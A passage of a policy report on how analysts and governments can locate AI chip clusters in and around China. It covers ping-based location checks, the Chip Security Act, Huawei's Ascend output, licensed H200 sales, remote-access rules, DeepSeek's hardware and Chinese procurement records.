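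This is enough for export enforcement, where the main question is often which country a chip is in. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judges the method much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. The method is far too coarse to find a building, since a circle with a radius of 400 kilometers covers about 500,000 square kilometers. If a chip doesn't reply at all, investigators would have a name to start with but no new location. The chip may have broken, or its owner may have switched it off, sold it or sent it to China.

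In the Megaspeed case, a system like this could have shown that large-scale diversion was very unlikely, if most of the missing 50,000 chips had replied to servers in Malaysia and Indonesia within a few milliseconds. Chips still in boxes can't reply, so someone would also have had to visit the warehouses. CSET recommends a similar combination of pings from a central system to produce leads and physical inspections to follow them up. It expects the cost to be "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the system's shortcomings have received too little attention.

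Even a perfect location check wouldn't show who uses a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Megaspeed's contracts with Apex raise the same problem. Even if every chip was at its documented location, the US government would still have wanted to know what Alibaba was doing with them.

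In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed optional software that estimates a chip's location, roughly to the country, from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presents it as a tool for operators to monitor their own equipment. Operators who want to hide their chips have little reason to install it, so it mostly confirms the locations of chips that were not under suspicion.

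### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*. The vote came a week after the Super Micro indictment. Supporters now want to attach the act to the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on December 3 that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip measures for that bill. The act was not law as of early December.

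The committee's version of the Chip Security Act, often described as a tracking law, leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. The options in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) include periodic site audits, ping-based checks, and certifications by American companies that control the chips. The evidence could therefore range from an inspector's count of chips in a particular building to a company's statement that none are missing. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate bill as introduced would require license holders to tell the Commerce Department if a chip was diverted, tampered with or found somewhere other than its licensed location.

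The Chinese government objected before any such law existed. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls to put tracking functions in exported chips. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system or control it. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and campaigned against adding them with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

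Supporters say the bill doesn't call for any of these. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that says the law does not require mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause is a good answer to the fear that Washington could switch off a customer's data center, but it is less likely to satisfy Beijing, which also objects to the tracking itself. A Chinese company that bought its chips legally might still have to let an American system check their location, and it would have even more reason to refuse if it thought the data could help someone plan an attack.

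Industry also objects on practical grounds. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's existing software makes Foster's account easy to believe, at least for a check that only has to identify which country a chip is in.

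The Center for AI Safety also argues that location checks would help American companies sell more chips, because BIS could approve exports it would otherwise block for fear of smuggling. That seems right if BIS trusts the checks enough to relax its licensing. So far it has tightened its licensing instead, with its November 2026 license rule for Malaysia and four other countries.

The committee's version of the act gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so chips exported before late 2027 might leave without any checking mechanism. The requirement applies when someone exports or reexports chips, or transfers them within a foreign country. The chips that Megaspeed imported through 2025 would therefore come under it only if they changed hands or crossed another border, and the Commerce Department would first have to learn of the transfer or reexport.

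## Clusters built without smuggled chips

A Chinese company can get a lot of computing power without smuggling by buying accelerators made in China, importing American ones under license, or renting chips in a data center abroad. A search for smuggled chips would miss all three, though each leaves records elsewhere.

### Chips made in China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips equal 880,000 H100e in computing power, which is more than the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China in total through 2025, but less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100e it expects from Nvidia in 2026.

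An accelerator's two main parts are a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sit beside the die and feed it data. Huawei has had trouble getting enough of either, and for two years it relied heavily on foreign supplies of both.

Most of the foreign dies came from TSMC. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. By its count, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. The older 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two, so the two years' shipments would take roughly 2 million dies. The TSMC stock could have covered them, with some left over to replace dies spoiled in packaging. In September 2025, the paper expected the stock to run out within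 nine months.

Huawei's main replacement is SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which has struggled with yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. Larger dies have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect. The dies in the 910C measure roughly 665 square millimeters. Suppose 40 percent of dies that size work. If defects are spread evenly, yield falls exponentially with area, so about 58 percent of 400-square-millimeter dies would work (0.4 raised to the power 400/665). A wafer also holds about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies, so it would produce about 2.4 times as many working ones. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei chose dies of about 400 square millimeters for the Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, even though the 950 has only about half the peak performance of an H100.

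Memory is now the tighter limit. Patel and colleagues count 13 million foreign HBM stacks that reached China, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month after the US announced HBM controls in December 2024, before companies had to comply. The dies from TSMC would have been enough for a similar number of 910Cs, about 1.45 million. From those two stockpiles alone, an analyst could have set a decent ceiling on what Huawei could build from foreign parts.

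Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 output by memory source. In the last column, each 950 counts as about 0.5 H100e and each 910C as just under 0.8.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM | 120,000 |
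| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

More than two-fifths of this computing power depends on foreign memory. This share comes from a model's median estimates, and Epoch AI calls the precise mix uncertain. However, the Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units.

Patel and colleagues had forecast a much worse year for Huawei. They thought China's main memory maker, CXMT, would produce enough HBM in 2026 for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and that Huawei could not reach even a million chips without more foreign memory. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is almost the same, partly because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's capacity. The forecasts differ mainly because Huawei put slower memory in half of its chips. Patel and colleagues had considered this but judged it unsuitable for the leading language models.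 Huawei sells these chips for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating the answer. A count of HBM stacks would therefore have missed half of the chips Huawei made in 2026, but those chips are of limited use for training.

### Tracing parts instead of chips

Nvidia servers enter China as finished machines, and their customs declarations may name a buyer. Huawei's Ascend chips are finished inside China, so the last foreign records cover their dies, their memory or the factory tools, and may date from a year or more before the chips are installed.

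The dies are probably the easiest of these to trace backward. A teardown of a 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. If TSMC burned its usual identifiers into its dies and kept records of them, it could look up which customer ordered the dies. That would identify the intermediary that bought them for Huawei, but not the data center where they ended up.

Company revenue can reveal an unusual flow of memory, but not which accelerators the memory went into. Patel and colleagues allege that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with non-functional chips that had usable HBM attached. They believe this trade has stopped, partly because revenue figures have returned to normal.

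Tracking chipmaking tools can locate a chip factory, but not the clusters that use its chips. The tools also give a loose upper limit on chip output. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and calculate that Huawei could get tens of millions of dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. The supply of memory runs out long before that, so an analyst who counted only lithography machines would overestimate the number of finished Ascend chips many times over.

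Tracing parts can therefore produce a national total, which is fairly accurate while the parts are foreign and scarce. It can't show where the chips are, because Huawei may use one delivery of memory in chips for hundreds of customers. Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 would fill about 180 of its largest planned systems, which link 8,192 chips each, or many thousands of ordinary server rooms. Any invoice or delivery note that connects a chip to a building is a Chinese document. If Huawei fills its own site at Horinger with Ascend chips, there may be no foreign seller with a record of the delivery.

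The foreign records will also become less useful. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT's HBM capacity will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Huawei could then make about 1 million H100e a year with Chinese HBM alone. That would be only about 1 percent of Nvidia's output, but outsiders would have few deliveries of foreign dies or memory to count. Other Chinese designers, including Cambricon and Alibaba, are competing for the same memory, so a total for Huawei would cover a shrinking share of the industry.

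### Licensed sales of the H200

The US government knows much more about the chips it licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. Under this rule, BIS decides case by case whether to license exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from the United States to users in China and Macau. Previously, it presumed that it would refuse these licenses.

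The rule limits memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The TPP limit is 21,000. An H200 has the same 8-bit peak as an H100, about 1,980 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A B200, at about 2.5 H100e, is far above the limit.

An exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, a licensed chip enters the United States for this process and then leaves, so American authorities have records of both its import and its export.

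Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026). Beijing then held up the imports. In mid-July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Reuters, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first sizable deliveries in August, about 10,000 chips each. The United States allows each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them must stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

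On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter ended October 25.

Published figures for these sales differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they count different things:

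| What the figure counts | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips covered by licenses for China | More than 879,000 | December 2025–May 2026 |
| H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November 2026 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China | $2.4 billion, or roughly 50,000–80,000 chips | Late July–October 25, 2026 |
| H200s delivered to several internet companies | About 10,000 each | By November 2026 |

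The chip count in the third row assumes a price of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, the range implied by the server prices in Megaspeed's orders and in Grunewald's estimate of licensed sales. The count fits the deliveries well. Subtracting Grunewald's figure of about 40,000 H200s on the mainland would leave 10,000 to 40,000 waiting elsewhere.

The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips doesn't fit the others. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes it to two unnamed people. At the same prices, that many chips would have cost $18 billion to $30 billion. Almost none had arrived by mid-July, so most would have had to reach Hong Kong during a quarter in which Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales. Perhaps the stockpile includes chips that Nvidia had not yet booked as sales or had sold to somebody else. Otherwise the figure is probably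 much too high. Nvidia's accounts are better evidence, since a company has good legal reasons to report its revenue correctly.

American export rules also treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse has reached China according to American export records but not mainland customs.

### What a license reveals about location

License applications contain information that an investigator could rarely get from a smuggling case. They identify the company that will receive the chips and describe its physical security measures. The receiving facility must also limit who can use the chips over the internet, and the exporter has to list any remote users who are located in China or seven other countries, or who have parent companies there. For a licensed cluster, BIS should know the owner, the maximum number of chips and at least some of the intended users.

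BIS may also know the building, but that is less certain because the delivery address could be a headquarters or a warehouse. Most of the checks happen before the chips leave the United States. If the buyer later wants to transfer the chips to another company in China, it needs a new license, which BIS would normally deny, but somebody has to tell BIS about the transfer first. Under the January rule, BIS will routinely confirm parts of what applicants certify, using any methods it sees fit. Physical inspections inside China depend on the Chinese government's cooperation.

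The license is probably most useful as a starting point for a search. If American officials know that ByteDance received 10,000 H200s in August, they can look for about 10 megawatts of new demand at ByteDance's known sites over the following months. The public can't do the same, because it has only round numbers from press reports and no delivery addresses.

### Computing power abroad

A Chinese company can also send its data to chips in another country. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives, which held data for training an AI model. Their employer, a Chinese company the newspaper did not name, had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. The engineers planned to train the model there and take it back to China.

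At eight chips per server, the company was renting about 2,400 chips, which would draw roughly 2.4 megawatts. An investigator could find the building fairly easily, since data center operators advertise their sites to attract customers. Customs records might also name the importer of the servers. But neither the advertisements nor the customs records would show that a Chinese company was training a model there that month. That information was in the rental contract, the operator's customer accounts and the contents of the suitcases.

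American rules required a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to another country. The January 2026 rule kept the presumption that licenses for such companies' sites abroad would be denied. But if a Malaysian company owned the chips and rented them out, the controls on physical exports generally didn't apply to its Chinese customers. The House of Representatives has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend the controls to remote access (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

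BIS acted without waiting for the Senate. Its new rule, in force since November 19, 2026, requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. If the 300 servers in Malaysia held H100s, their combined TPP was about three times the threshold.

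The threshold applies to the total across linked data centers, which are networked to share work. The rule also covers changes of use, so an operator that bought its chips for local customers needs a license before it rents a large number of them to a Chinese company. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. If they don't, they "face future export restrictions", a phrase that leaves the penalty unclear. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal are contestable.

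The rule matters for finding clusters because it creates records of who uses them. Exporters and data centers have to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. By spring 2027, BIS could have a list of data centers in Southeast Asia and the Chinese companies that rent from them, which would be better information on users than anyone has published about clusters inside China. The list will be incomplete if operators don't apply or if customers rent through intermediaries whose owners nobody can identify, as in the dispute over who owns Megaspeed. It could also go out of date quickly, because a customer can leave when its contract ends while the chips stay in place.

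Rented capacity also makes it harder to call a cluster a rival's. The building may belong to a Malaysian company, contain American chips and serve customers from several countries. Only about half of Malaysia's capacity serves the Chinese market, by Teoh's account, so Chinese and other customers may well share a building.

### Which chips DeepSeek has used

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is a good test of how much outsiders can learn about a particular user's hardware. It became famous in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model based on its earlier model V3. Few companies have attracted more attention from chip analysts, who still disagree about which chips DeepSeek has.

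DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks of continuous use. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023. A cluster of that size would draw about 2 megawatts, well below the level at which satellite images reliably reveal a data center. If DeepSeek's account is right, the model that alarmed American investors was trained in a fairly small server hall on chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them, so the cluster would not have appeared in smuggling records.

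SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, including H800s, H100s and H20s. This estimate and DeepSeek's figure could both be true, although many people thought they conflicted. DeepSeek gave the size of the cluster that trained one model, while SemiAnalysis estimated all the chips the company could use for research, experiments and answering customers.

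Accounts conflict more directly on which type of chip DeepSeek used. In June 2025, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither published records that would settle the question. Nvidia should know how many H800s it sold and to whom, but its sales records wouldn't show chips that DeepSeek rented or bought from a reseller.

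DeepSeek has also tried Chinese hardware. Huawei sent engineers to help it train a later model, R2, on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues also attribute a delay in DeepSeek's next model to Huawei's chips. They wrote in September 2025 that Western hardware still produced most of the output of DeepSeek's models, though some of that hardware may belong to other companies, since anyone can download the models and run them. These accounts make it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its leading models of 2025 on Ascend clusters, but it could still have used Ascends to answer users' queries, which is easier than training.

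Later claims concern Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells to develop its next model. Nvidia called the alleged scheme far-fetched and said it had seen no evidence of it. In February 2026, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. This is the only one of these accounts that includes the chips' location, and the official would not explain how the US government knew.

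## Chinese tenders, project approvals and company filings

Customs declarations and court cases show chips moving toward China, but usually not which building they reach. Chinese domestic records include county approvals of data centers, university tenders for servers, and listed companies' disclosures of contracts. These documents often name a place and a buyer, and sometimes a chip model, but an analyst still has to find out whether the chips arrived.

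### Who has to publish what

China's Government Procurement Law covers government bodies and public institutions, including state universities and hospitals, when they spend public money. For larger purchases, they normally have to publish a tender describing what they want. Later they publish an award notice that lists the supplier, the price, and the models and quantities of the main items. They may withhold state secrets.

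China's armed forces also publish procurement notices, though they buy under separate rules. Costello (2026) analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, written for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Many of the notices named Nvidia products and appeared on the military's own procurement channels.

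State-owned companies mostly come under a different law, which requires open bidding for large construction projects and their main equipment. Publicly listed companies must disclose contracts big enough to matter to investors.

Any state-owned or private company that builds a data center must register the project with the local authorities, and large electricity users also need an energy review. These approvals give the site, the planned size and the investment. They usually come before the equipment orders, so a chip model listed in an approval shows only what the developer intended to use. A completion notice, like the one for Huawei's site at Horinger, comes after construction and is better evidence of what the developer built.

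An unlisted company such as ByteDance has to disclose very little beyond project registrations. It can buy 10,000 accelerators with its own money without publishing a tender or an award notice. If it rents space for them, even the project registration will be in the landlord's name. Alibaba and Tencent are listed, but they report their equipment spending as a total, not by site.

### The planned data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai

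The best-known investigation based on these records is Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* (July 2025). Its reporters read investment approvals, tender documents and company filings from China's western deserts and found plans for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centers. Operators in Xinjiang wanted to put most of them in a single compound, which would be big enough to train large language models like DeepSeek's.

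RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports more of Bloomberg's figures. Local governments in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024. The planned chips were restricted H100s and H200s, and about 70 percent of the planned computing power was in a single compound.

Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* places the compound in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, and estimates that it has 80,500 chips, calculated as 70 percent of 115,000. The estimate is fair if the compound has the same mix of chips as the other projects. A cluster that size would draw about 80 megawatts, enough to stand out easily in satellite images.

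Bloomberg calculated that the 39 projects together would need more than 14,000 servers, which fits the chip total at eight chips per server. In one of the larger projects, Nyocor, an energy company from Tianjin, planned to install 625 H100 servers in phases, starting with 250 servers, or 2,000 chips.

In Yiwu, Bloomberg found construction under way and a large solar power tower already standing. The reporters asked eight data center operators in the county for interviews, but the operators ignored the requests, refused them, or agreed and then canceled at short notice. The visit confirmed that somebody was building data centers in the place the documents named, which customs records have never done. It didn't show which chips the data centers would use or whether the builder had any.

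The documents did not explain how the companies would get the chips, and neither the companies nor Chinese officials would say. People familiar with American smuggling investigations told Bloomberg that they hadn't known about the construction in Xinjiang. They believed there were restricted chips in China, but they knew of no smuggling network able to obtain more than 100,000 of them and send them all to one place.

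Two senior officials from the Biden administration thought China had around 25,000 restricted chips. RCR Wireless attributes this estimate to US officials in general, but Tom's Hardware reports that it came from two people and that other estimates differed. Their figure was also near the bottom of the range that CNAS had published a month earlier for 2024 alone.

### From a plan to a working cluster

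Bloomberg said it had no evidence that China had obtained the 115,000 chips or could obtain them. Other outlets were less careful. Asia Business Daily's headline, *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, presented the plan as a completed purchase, although the article itself questioned whether China could get the chips.

A chip in a Chinese document may be at any of four stages, and each needs its own evidence:

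| Stage | Records that can show it | What can still go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared plan | Project approval, open tender | The developer may never get the money, the chips or the customers | The 39 projects in Xinjiang and Qinghai |
| Purchase | Award notice, signed contract | The supplier may fail to deliver, or may substitute another model | Four A100s for a state research institute |
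| Delivery | Acceptance report, inventory | The chips may stay in their boxes, or the owner may resell them | Eight H200s that a Beijing professor advertises as the laboratory's own |
| Working cluster | Research paper naming the hardware, power use | The owner may move the chips or change what they do | Four H200s that Shanghai researchers used to train a model |

Most of the 39 projects were at the first stage when Bloomberg wrote about them. By June 2025, at least seven were under construction or had won tenders to supply AI computing services. An operator that wins such a tender has a customer but still has to obtain the chips.

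### What has come out since

Very little has become public about the Yiwu compound since then. Ten months later, *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), a C4ADS study of data centers in Xinjiang, cites Bloomberg's figure and still says that companies plan to install the 115,000 chips.

More is known about other projects in the region. NDTV's *Explained* (2025) carries a December 2025 Reuters review of more than 100 Chinese tenders and academic papers. The review describes a project in Burqin County, in northern Xinjiang, with 1,000 servers that use Chinese chips and 100 that use H100s or H200s. The developers unveiled it in October 2024, so it may be one of Bloomberg's 39 projects.

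Reuters also found a June 2025 tender from a company called Urumqi Jiangsuan that outlines a 20,000-petaflop center with more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 gaming cards and 4,500 servers of Huawei's Ascend 910C. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) The total is hard to reconcile with the list of hardware. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts the 910C at about 0.75 petaflops at 16-bit precision. If each server held eight of them, the Huawei chips alone would provide 27,000 petaflops. The servers may hold fewer chips, or the 20,000 petaflops may cover only part of the project, but an estimate of the cluster's size based on this tender could be wrong by a factor of two.

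The 39 projects would need about 14,000 servers, which would cost about $4.2 billion at $300,000 each. The American officials' doubts about supply look weaker now than they did in July 2025, because smugglers could plausibly have supplied that many. The Super Micro case has since revealed the alleged diversion of up to $2.5 billion of servers, and Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is several times what the projects would need. But the doubt that anyone could gather so many chips in one place still stands, because no public smuggling case traces a server to Xinjiang.

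### Exact about the buyer, blind to the big clusters

Public institutions leave a much clearer record of their purchases. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) examined procurement contracts from July 1, 2025 to January 15, 2026. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million). The buyers were in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing.

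Individual records can specify the buyer, the chips and their intended use. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, awarded a contract for four A100s for a "refined communications management platform". C4ADS identified the supplier as a subsidiary of the technology conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup and noted that it was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to help operate a container terminal remotely. The university's tender was still open when C4ADS published it, so it is unclear whether all 56 chips had got past the planning stage.

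No smuggling prosecution has identified an end user this precisely. But the 56 chips would fill only seven servers, and they were spread over six cities. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents, so C4ADS found roughly one chip for every ten thousand in that estimate. C4ADS says most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defense industry, so the purchases matter for export enforcement, but they are much less useful for finding large clusters.

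C4ADS (2024) searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for a New York Times investigation and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. The Reuters review found that the air force's medical university in Xi'an and a state-run AI institute in Hefei had each asked for eight H200s.

Reuters also found some bigger orders. A company owned by Binhai County, in Jiangsu province, issued a tender for 48 servers with a total of 384 H200s. In Hubei province, Xiaogan Yunqi Data Technology told regulators that it would install 128 H200 servers for the state telecoms company China Unicom by March 2026, at a cost of 307 million yuan. That budget is believable, since it comes to about $340,000 per server, a normal price for an eight-chip machine. An analyst would still need a later record to know whether the servers arrived.

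Even the Unicom project would have only about 1,000 chips and draw about a megawatt. Most buyers who need tens of thousands of accelerators are internet companies, which don't have to publish tenders. Procurement records therefore complement satellite images fairly well, since they reveal clusters too small to identify from above but often miss the large buildings that satellites can show. Xinjiang was unusual because developers there listed chip models and quantities in the paperwork for large projects.

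### Inflated plans and missing models

Local officials and developers have reasons to make a project sound big. Kondi describes how officials use national programs to justify their own projects and attract companies with subsidies and land. Tom's Hardware reports that Xinjiang also offered a 20 percent discount on electricity. A developer who asks for cheap land and power has an incentive to promise the best chips available, and can easily write "H100" on an application. The approval stays on record even if the developer fails to get the chips, or finishes the building and finds too few customers to keep it busy.

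Announcements of finished projects can also mislead. Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the energy company Envision opened a campus in Inner Mongolia that supports a million graphics processors. But the campus's 2 gigawatts are a planned total, and the million seems to be the number of processors the site could hold.

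Official regional figures support this reading. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) puts Inner Mongolia's total computing capacity at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026. That equals about 183,000 H100s if the figure refers to 8-bit operations, or 367,000 if it refers to 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs half as fast. Some of that capacity is in the region's other data centers, so the new campus was very likely far from full when it opened.

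The same ambiguity affects Xinjiang's claim to have already built a data center with 24,000 petaflops. Tom's Hardware says this is equivalent to about 12,000 H100s, which is right if the figure is for 8-bit precision. If it is for 16-bit precision, the equivalent is about 24,000 H100s.

Buyers have reasons to reveal less than they know. C4ADS found restricted chips in large orders that covered many products and vendors, and Costello found American accelerators inside servers that the records described as "domestic". Some of these buyers may have been hiding the chips from the US government. But Kondi notes that some Xinjiang projects must use Chinese technology, so a buyer could also want to hide an Nvidia chip from the Chinese government.

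The Wire China found official procurement data that concealed the purchaser's name, which usually means the purchaser is a sensitive state body. Buyers can also rent chips instead of ordering them. Beihang University, which does defense research, issued a tender for rented computing power at the level of an H200. Such a tender identifies the user but not the location of the chips.

Search methods also affect what researchers find. Kondi searched about 420,000 projects that authorities in Xinjiang had approved for mentions of data centers, and found only chips below the export-control thresholds. Bloomberg found plans for tens of thousands of H100s and H200s in the same region. The two studies probably covered different documents. Kondi's search used the Chinese term for "data center", but many AI projects are called "intelligent computing centers" instead. The authorities may also have removed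 or edited some records after Bloomberg's article appeared, though there is no direct evidence of this.

Records can be extremely detailed without helping to locate large clusters. One of Kondi's case studies is a vocational school whose 796,900-yuan contract lists ten desktop computers, with their processors and graphics cards, and 15 facial recognition devices, but nobody has published a comparable record for the compound in Yiwu.

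Some buyers still name the chips they purchase. WireScreen reports that Tsinghua University awarded contracts for A100s and H100s between November 2025 and May 2026, well after journalists had begun searching such records. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so a university may see no reason to hide the purchases.

### Narrowing access for foreign readers

These records are now harder for foreigners to read. Bloomberg's *China restricts overseas access to corporate registry databases* (2023) reported that Wind, a financial data company, had stopped giving clients outside the mainland access to its registry of more than 200 million enterprises. Two similar services, Qichacha and TianYanCha, were also unavailable abroad. beSpacific's *China Locks Information on the Country Inside a Black Box* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that lists procurement documents among the restricted records.

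Tenders often name obscure firms, so analysts use company registries to find out who owns them. For example, an analyst would need to look up Urumqi Jiangsuan's shareholders to learn whether it belongs to a local government or an internet company. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) points out that older research also became hard to check because Qichacha, a company database, began asking users for a Chinese phone number. According to the South China Morning Post, Qichacha later won Beijing's approval for an international version with the same types of data, starting with business customers in Singapore and Hong Kong.

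Government websites have become less accessible as well. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tested all 13,508 official Chinese government sites from 14 locations in November 2025. Of these sites, 91 percent loaded from Shanghai, about two thirds from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and fewer than half from everywhere else.

Only about 10 percent of the sites deliberately blocked foreign visitors. Most of the other failures were timeouts, which Brussee attributes mainly to poor connections into and within China. The deliberate blocking is concentrated in certain places, including some that matter for AI. Government departments in Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang block foreign access to some of their sites, as does the city of Hefei.

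Brussee found no sign of a single national policy of blocking foreign visitors. Local officials face penalties if their websites leak secrets, but none if foreigners can't open them, so blocking is the safe choice. The central government has encouraged this caution. In 2022 the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to prevent leaks of state secrets through "data aggregation", which means combining many harmless documents to learn something sensitive. One example would be adding up the chips listed in dozens of county approvals.

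The restrictions have slowed this research, but C4ADS and WireScreen were still doing it in 2026. An analyst abroad will find more projects in provinces whose websites still load, and could easily mistake a province with a blocked website for one with no data centers.

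## Orders for transformers, turbines and cooling equipment

A large cluster needs a lot of electricity whether its chips are smuggled, licensed or made in China, and someone has to buy the equipment that delivers the power and removes the heat. Manufacturers build much of this equipment to order, and buyers often order it years ahead. Buyers size it to the load, so its ratings give a rough idea of how much computing a site will hold. A large transformer can weigh more than 100 tons, so it is much harder to resell quietly than a crate of servers. In many places, a developer also needs a permit before installing fuel-burning equipment.

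Product codes are more useful for this equipment than for chips because the Harmonized System has separate codes for liquid-filled transformers above 10,000 kilovolt-amperes (8504.23), gas turbines above 5,000 kilowatts (8411.82) and diesel generating sets above 375 kilovolt-amperes (8502.13). An analyst can therefore count imports of large units fairly well, but can't tell from the codes which units are for data centers.

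| Equipment | What it does | Wait or backlog in 2026 | Records that may show it | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
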